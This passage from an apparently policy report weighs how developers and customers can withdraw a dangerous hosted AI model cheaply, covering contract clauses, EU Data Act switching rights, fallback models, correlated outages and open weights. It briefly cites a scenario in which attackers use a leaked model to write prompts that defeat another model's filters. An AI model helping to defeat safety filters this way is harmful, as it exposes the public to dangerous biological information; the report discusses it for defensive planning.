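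If reading claims is a critical function for an insurer, the insurer should already know which other model or staff could take over. That preparation lowers its switching cost and shortens any time without a service. But the benefit depends on testing the plan with a sample of real claims, because a review in a meeting will not reveal whether the insurer's prompts fail on the fallback model.

Exit plans also tend to be written for an orderly departure. Article 30 requires contracts for critical functions to include a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service. This protects a bank whose supplier is closing or has ended the contract, but it could also give the bank grounds to insist that the supplier keep running a dangerous model for months. The bank and its supplier could avoid this conflict by agreeing that the transition period covers the service and not any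 particular model. The supplier could then replace the model at once and keep the rest of the service running.

Separate plans can still fail together. If most European banks name the same fallback model, it could run short as carboplatin did.

### Switching rights under the EU Data Act

The EU Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of cloud and similar services the right to switch suppliers. A contract can require at most two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave. The supplier then normally has 30 days to help with the move, or up to seven months if a faster move is technically unfeasible. It must keep the service running in the meantime and let the customer export its data. From 12 January 2027, it may not charge for the switch.

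Many hosted AI models probably fall under these rules, though this depends on how the supplier sells them. The Act should make it easier for customers of such models to take away stored documents, chat histories and perhaps an agent's memory. It does little about prompts that work well with only one model, or the tests a customer has to repeat when switching. A supplier may also refuse to hand over the weights of a fine-tuned version because they would reveal its trade secrets.

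Suppose $10,000 of the $60,000 switching cost in the earlier example came from moving data and paying exit fees. If the Data Act removed all of that, the withdrawal cost would fall from $780 million to $680 million, and withdrawal would be worthwhile at a 0.68% chance of harm instead of 0.78%. The improvement is modest because most of the switching cost comes from work that can't be transferred by exporting data.

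The Act's timetable is designed for customers who choose to leave, but customers may get no notice of a safety withdrawal. A developer can switch off a model without deleting customers' stored data, though, so they should still be able to collect it afterwards.

### A clause for safety withdrawals

A contract written with dangerous models in mind could combine six terms.

| Part | What the contract would provide |
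|---|---|
| Trigger | The developer may restrict or withdraw a model if credible evidence shows that it could cause death, serious injury or very large losses, or if an authority lawfully orders it. Commercial reasons do not count. |
| Decision | A named safety officer may act alone. An independent reviewer receives the evidence within seven days. |
| Notice | None before acting if the danger is severe and could be immediate; 72 hours if it is serious but less urgent; 30 days otherwise. |
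| Fallback | The developer offers the most suitable safe model it has, at no higher price, and keeps customers' data available. Customers keep a tested substitute for critical work. |
| Payment | Customers pay nothing for the withdrawn model and receive a credit equal to their usual fees for up to 30 days. They can claim damages only if the developer acted in bad faith or concealed the danger. |
| Precedence | These terms override promises of uptime, notice or continued access, as far as the law allows. |

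Buyers would worry that a developer could use the trigger to get rid of a model that was merely unprofitable. Excluding commercial reasons helps only if somebody can check the developer's real reasons, which is the reviewer's job. The developer would worry that a court might decide a year later that its evidence had been too weak. The contract should therefore require a court to judge the decision by what the developer knew at the time. Amazon's findings about Fable 5 might have met this test in June, even though Anthropic's later experiments suggested that they were minor. The trigger should cover restrictions as well as withdrawals, because a developer legally protected only for a full shutdown would have less reason to try a filter first.

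A military customer is unlikely to let a company's safety officer switch off a model during an operation, and on a closed network the developer may be unable to switch it off anyway. The contract could instead require the developer to warn the customer, and the customer to decide within, say, 24 hours whether to stop using the model. Executives may also dislike giving one employee the power to cost the company billions of dollars. But in the antiviral scenario by O'Brien and colleagues, the security team's leader had to act before the chief executive woke up. The reviewer can check such a decision afterward, without delaying it. If the reviewer found that the developer had acted in bad faith, the customers could claim damages, but the reviewer could not order the developer to turn the model back on.

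Customers will want notice before every withdrawal, but its value to them has to justify the extra risk of leaving the model on. In the earlier example, suppose the model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm over 18 days, spread evenly. Leaving it on for another 72 hours adds about $167 million of expected harm, so the notice would have to save the 10,000 customers an average of nearly $17,000 each. Thirty days at the same rate would add about $1.7 billion, more than twice the total cost of the withdrawal. Notice also gives malicious users a reason to act quickly. Developers may be tempted to call every danger severe so that they can skip the notice, and the reviewer should check for this. If the danger comes from misuse by outsiders, a hospital could keep supervised access until a fixed end date.

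The fallback model a developer chooses may do a particular customer's work badly, so buyers should ask for access to it before any withdrawal and test it on their own cases. Without such tests, Zava warns, an evaluation period is "just a countdown". Testing tools can also disappear, as OpenAI had scheduled its evaluation service to shut down on 30 November 2026, the same day that Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer cannot sensibly guarantee a fallback in every case, since its other models may share the danger or it may lack the computers to serve everyone at once. If it has no safe model to offer, customers will need substitutes they have prepared themselves. The contract should also cover permanent loss of the model, which LIBOR's early fallback clauses did not do for the benchmark.

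Payment is likely to be the hardest part to agree on. At $200 a day, a customer would receive a $3,600 credit for an 18-day withdrawal that cost it $78,000. It would reasonably object to bearing the rest when the developer had sold it a dangerous product. But more compensation would make withdrawal more expensive for the developer, which could discourage it from withdrawing the model. In the earlier example, the developer lost $100 million by withdrawing the model and would bear only $2 billion of a $100 billion disaster.

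| What the developer pays customers | Total cost of withdrawing to the developer | Chance of harm at which it gains by withdrawing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100 million | 5% |
| Fee credits | $136 million | 6.8% |
| Full damages | $880 million | 44% |

Full damages would make the developer count everything its customers lose from a withdrawal, while it still counted only a fiftieth of the harm from leaving the model on. They would be appropriate if the developer also had to pay for the whole disaster, because it would then gain by withdrawing the model once the chance of disaster reached 0.88%, close to the best threshold for society. Until then, credits are a compromise that gives the developer some reason to test its models carefully before release, and customers with more at stake can buy insurance or prepare a better fallback. Developers may object even to credits, since their standard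 terms promise little or nothing, but they might accept them in return for a clear right to withdraw a model.

A buyer that has negotiated hard for continuity will resist a term that overrides it. The developer could agree to end the override when the danger ends, and to let the customer cancel and recover any prepaid fees if the model is unavailable for more than 30 days. The override also has legal limits that the two sides cannot remove by agreement. GSA's clause overrides a supplier's commercial terms, so a developer selling to a federal agency would need the withdrawal exception in the government contract itself. A bank would still need the transition period that DORA requires. Resellers also need matching terms with their own customers. Otherwise, a developer could withdraw a model without breaching its contracts and leave a reseller liable for a service it could no longer provide.

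## Ways of deploying a model that keep withdrawal cheap

A contract can protect a developer that withdraws a dangerous model, but the developer's customers still lose the service. How much they lose depends partly on how the developer released the model and how both sides prepared. In the running example, 10,000 customers each pay $60,000 to switch and lose $1,000 a day by using a worse substitute. Over 18 days, their losses total $780 million. Several measures can lower that total, but all of them cost something even if the developer never withdraws the model.

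| Measure | What it lowers | Cost in normal times | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release with limits on critical uses | The number of customers affected and the largest losses | Some customers wait for the benefits | Early users don't reveal the danger, or customers ignore the limits |
| Keeping the previous model running | Switching cost | Computers and staff for two models | The older model has the same danger |
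| Automatic fallback | Time without a service | Testing the substitute | The substitute works badly and nobody notices |
| Tested replacement from another supplier | Switching cost and time without a service | A second contract and repeated tests | Both suppliers fail together |
| Rehearsed shutdown | Delays and mistakes | Interrupted work | The drill is easier than the emergency |
| Register of users who need continuity | The largest losses | Collecting and updating records | Attackers take over a listed account |
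| Precise access controls | The number of customers cut off | Identity checks for everyone | Banned users return with stolen accounts |

### Limiting who depends on a new model

A developer can release a model to a small group first and bar it from critical work until the users have a fallback. The restriction on critical work may matter more. In the version of the example with 100 hospitals, the hospitals account for $900 million of the $1.67 billion withdrawal cost. Keeping them off the model until they have an approved substitute would remove more than half of that cost while affecting 1% of customers. The hospitals would go without a useful tool in the meantime, and some patients might be worse off.

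To enforce such a limit, the developer must know who its users are. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who reach a model through another company's product are harder to identify. A hospital could come to depend on a model inside its record-keeping software without the developer knowing.

A register of users who need continuity has the same weakness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest sorting customers into individuals, businesses and safety-critical users, and contacting the safety-critical ones first. The developer could also cut those users off later than everyone else. Many customers would then claim to be safety-critical, so the developer could require a tested fallback before adding anyone to the register. With a fallback ready, listed users would need continued access for days instead of months.

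Attackers would have good reason to steal an approved customer's account. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' invented scenarios, people use one company's leaked model to write prompts that defeat the filters on another company's model, which starts giving out dangerous biological information. That second company considers keeping its approved customers connected, but decides to cut them off too because the attackers could hack into their accounts.

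More precise access controls would have helped Anthropic in June, when it shut out everyone because it could not check users' nationality. Suppose the danger comes from 200 of the 10,000 customers. Cutting off only those 200 costs $15.6 million. This would be worthwhile once the chance of a $100 billion harm exceeded about 0.03%, even if 40% of the harm continued through stolen accounts. Withdrawing the model from everyone would be worthwhile only above 0.78%. Precise controls require every customer to prove its identity and the developer to protect the records. Resellers would have to make the same checks, or banned users could buy access from them.

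### Falling back to another model

Keeping the previous model running lets customers who have used it return to it and avoid most of the cost of switching. If all 10,000 customers could return at no cost, the cost of withdrawal would fall from $780 million to $180 million. But newer customers may never have used the previous model. If half of the 10,000 had to pay the full $60,000 each to switch, the total would be $480 million, and the saving would keep shrinking as new customers arrived.

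Running an older model takes computers that the developer could use for something else. But withdrawing the newer model in an emergency frees its computers, and the developer can use them to run the older one. A rival that takes in the same customers does not have these freed computers. The developer has to move them quickly, because a model with few servers can be overwhelmed. On 14 July 2026, a configuration error sent too much of ChatGPT's web traffic to a small part of its capacity, and some users could not load the site for about 40 minutes, according to OpenAI (2026).

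Fable 5's automatic fallback, which passes blocked requests to an Opus model, is on by default in Claude's apps, but developers using the API have to opt in. According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, the API feature at first worked only from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, and only on Anthropic's own API and Claude Platform on AWS. Customers who reached Fable 5 through Bedrock therefore couldn't use it.

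Because the classifiers also catch harmless requests, many customers have seen how Opus handles a little of their work. This does not prepare them well for losing Fable 5 altogether, since the blocked requests are mostly about subjects such as hacking and biology. The substitute can also change. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes sending blocked biology requests to Opus 5, so a customer that had tested only Opus 4.8 would have to test again. Anthropic warns that the substitute may also block the request.

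After the June suspension, Gartner advised companies not to rely on Anthropic's automatic fallback. It recommended choosing a substitute for each kind of work according to how risky the work was, and considering models from OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic's own. It advised pausing any work that could not tolerate lower quality, different safety behaviour or different tool use. Gartner also said companies should deal first with their most critical work and with agents that act largely on their own. It thought people, instead of a weaker model, might have to take back processes that had depended on frontier-level ability.

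This is sound advice for a bank whose agents can move money, because a substitute that makes subtle mistakes could do more damage than an error message. It matters much less to a small company that uses a model to draft marketing emails. That company can probably accept the supplier's default and check the results, which takes less work than ranking everything it does by risk.

### Testing a replacement before it is needed

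A customer that keeps a tested replacement from another supplier pays much of the switching cost in advance, and keeps paying as both models change. Suppose it spends $20,000 a year on this and can then switch for $5,000 instead of $60,000. It saves $55,000 in a withdrawal, so the spending is worthwhile only if the chance of a withdrawal is above 36% a year. For a hospital that would lose $9 million over 18 days without a replacement, spending $200,000 a year is worthwhile if that chance is above about 2%.

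Most ordinary customers will therefore prepare too little, because each one counts only its own savings and not how much easier its ability to switch makes it for the developer to withdraw a dangerous model. Developers could give discounts to customers that show they have a working replacement, and regulators could require one, as the EU's rules for banks partly do.

Many companies have not deployed AI in a way that makes a model easy to replace. IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk* reports an early 2026 IBM survey of 1,000 executives, in which 71% said it would be difficult to switch their main AI supplier or model and 91% did not fully understand what their AI systems depended on. IBM sells services to companies with these problems, and the survey recorded opinions rather than attempts to switch.

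The simplest way to rehearse a withdrawal is to take the main model out of a workflow for a while. Ticong (2026) recommends this in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* and says employees should be able to finish the same task without asking for new access, rebuilding prompts or waiting for engineers. If a drill stopped a customer's work completely for two hours, four times a year, it would cost about $3,300. A customer with a working fallback would lose far less.

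O'Brien and colleagues also want developers' staff to train for the most likely and most severe emergencies, and to know beforehand which decisions they can make. They mention the cord on Toyota's production lines that lets any worker stop the line. A developer that gave many employees similar power would act faster but would also have more false alarms.

Drills can give false confidence. Staff who know the date can prepare, and two hours without a model won't reveal problems that appear in the second week. A company that practises alone also won't learn whether the rival could serve all 10,000 customers at once.

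### When separate AI services fail together

Outages test these preparations without warning. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.72 million problem reports from American users by Ookla, a company that measures internet services. Ookla counted the days on which a service received more than ten times its usual number of reports. Across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, there were six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, of which Claude had 39. Part of that rise reflects Claude's growth. Claude had almost no reports in early 2025, which lowered its usual number for the whole period and made later days more likely to be counted.

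Notebookcheck put total downtime over 90 days at roughly eight hours for ChatGPT and 13 for Claude. If the two failed independently, they would be down at the same time for only about three minutes, so a customer that could switch between them would hardly ever be without a service.

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were disrupted at the same time. Ticong put the overlap at 93 minutes. If ChatGPT and Claude failed independently, that much overlap would take about eight years to accumulate. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed its original fault after 34 minutes and recorded another period of errors later, so the true overlap may have been shorter. Returning to an older Claude model would not have helped, because the incident also affected Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6.

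Nobody has established a common cause for the outages. Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, blamed an outage at its data centre in Memphis and apologised to the "compute partners" it had affected. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed in May to use more than 300 megawatts of capacity at a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, but Anthropic said only that Claude had suffered an infrastructure problem. OpenAI blamed a routing error. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reports a theory among users that people who had lost Claude and Grok overloaded ChatGPT. OpenAI's explanation does not support this theory, but a large withdrawal could overload other models in this way.

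In *The AI resilience challenge*, published on 23 November 2026, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen distinguish two ways that losses from shared failures can spread (Cueto, 2026, *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*). Concentration means that many organisations rely on the same supplier, model or data centre, so one breakdown stops them all. Correlation means that separate systems make similar mistakes because they share data, design or ways of reaching decisions, even while all are running normally.

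When a developer withdraws a dangerous model, a replacement with the same fault is a greater worry than one that is offline. The customer notices an outage at once, but a replacement can run normally and still have the fault. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* makes a similar argument about groups of AI agents, that models trained on similar data with similar techniques tend to have the same blind spots, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right.

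The Zurich study is based on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the study identifies ways that systems could fail together but does not measure how often they do or what it costs. The study's advice is still practical. Companies should trace what their suppliers depend on, and test whether they can keep critical work going, override an AI system's decisions or switch to something else. For example, a company that pays for both Claude and Grok in case one has an outage should at least check whether they run in the same data center.

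### Hosted models and open weights

The developer's measures all work only if the developer or its cloud partners host the model and can stop, limit or restore the service. The developer gives up that control when it publishes the weights. O'Brien and colleagues excluded open-weight models from their proposal because the restrictions they discuss would be largely unenforceable.

A developer could still ask people to delete an open-weight model, and cloud companies could refuse to run it. Careful companies would probably comply and lose a useful service. People who wanted to misuse the model could keep their copies and remove its safeguards by training it further. A recall might therefore cause much of the usual disruption while preventing little of the harm. In the scenario with the leaked model, the company could take its own hosted model offline, but nobody could recall the leaked one that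 the attackers were using.

The same permanence protects customers from being cut off. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep using it through a government order, a contract dispute, a price rise or the developer's bankruptcy. Foreign governments that lost Fable 5 overnight have good reason to value this protection. But the company has to buy or rent hardware, employ people to run it and often accept a model less capable than the best hosted ones.

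Open weights can even make it easier to withdraw a hosted model. A hospital that has tested an open-weight model on its own servers can switch to it when its usual model is withdrawn, instead of competing with thousands of other customers for a rival provider's capacity. Open-weight models that are good enough for such work and not dangerous would be valuable fallbacks.

It is hard to know which models those are. A developer that hosts a model can publish its weights later, but it cannot take them back once they are published. Following Henry's reasoning about irreversible steps, it makes sense to host a model first, learn from its use and release the weights only if no serious danger appears. The release would protect customers from being cut off, though the model would be older by then. Some risk would remain, because people may find ways to make a model more capable long after its release.

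### How easy switching can backfire

When other models share the danger, easy switching can cause more misuse to move to them after a withdrawal. Software that switches suppliers automatically will send malicious requests to the next model just as it sends ordinary ones, so someone misusing the withdrawn model might not notice the change.

The developer can reduce this by warning its rivals privately before it cuts off access, or as soon as possible afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues recommend sharing information whenever similar models could have the same problem. If the danger is a jailbreak, a rival might block the technique before the withdrawn model's users arrive, while legitimate customers could still switch to the rival's model.

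Easy switching may also encourage customers to rely more on frontier models as a class. A company that can replace Claude with GPT in an hour may see little reason to keep staff who could do the work without either. Suppose the cost of switching falls from $60,000 to $5,000, and customers respond by giving the models twice as much work. Each customer would then lose $2,000 a day with a worse substitute and $20,000 a day with no substitute. The table compares 18-day withdrawals, assuming four developers with 10,000 customers each.

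| | Switching costs $60,000 | Switching costs $5,000, with twice the work |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing one developer's model | $780 million | $410 million |
| Withdrawing all four developers' models | $7.2 billion | $14.4 billion |

Easy switching saves $370 million when one developer withdraws its model and adds $7.2 billion when all four do. It therefore lowers the total cost of withdrawals only if single withdrawals outnumber withdrawals of all four by more than about 19 to one. If customers gave the models only a quarter more work, that threshold would be less than four to one. Nobody seems to have measured how much customers' dependence grows when switching is easier, so the choice between these assumptions is a guess. The comparison also leaves out what customers gain from using the models more while they are available.

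Customers can avoid much of this problem by keeping a fallback that is not a frontier model, such as an older and less capable model, ordinary software or trained staff. If every customer in the example could do half of its work equally well that way, withdrawing all four models would again cost $7.2 billion. Keeping staff trained is expensive, so regulators could require a fallback only for critical work. A hospital, for instance, might need another supplier's model in case it lost its usual one, and enough trained staff to treat urgent cases if every frontier model had to be switched off.
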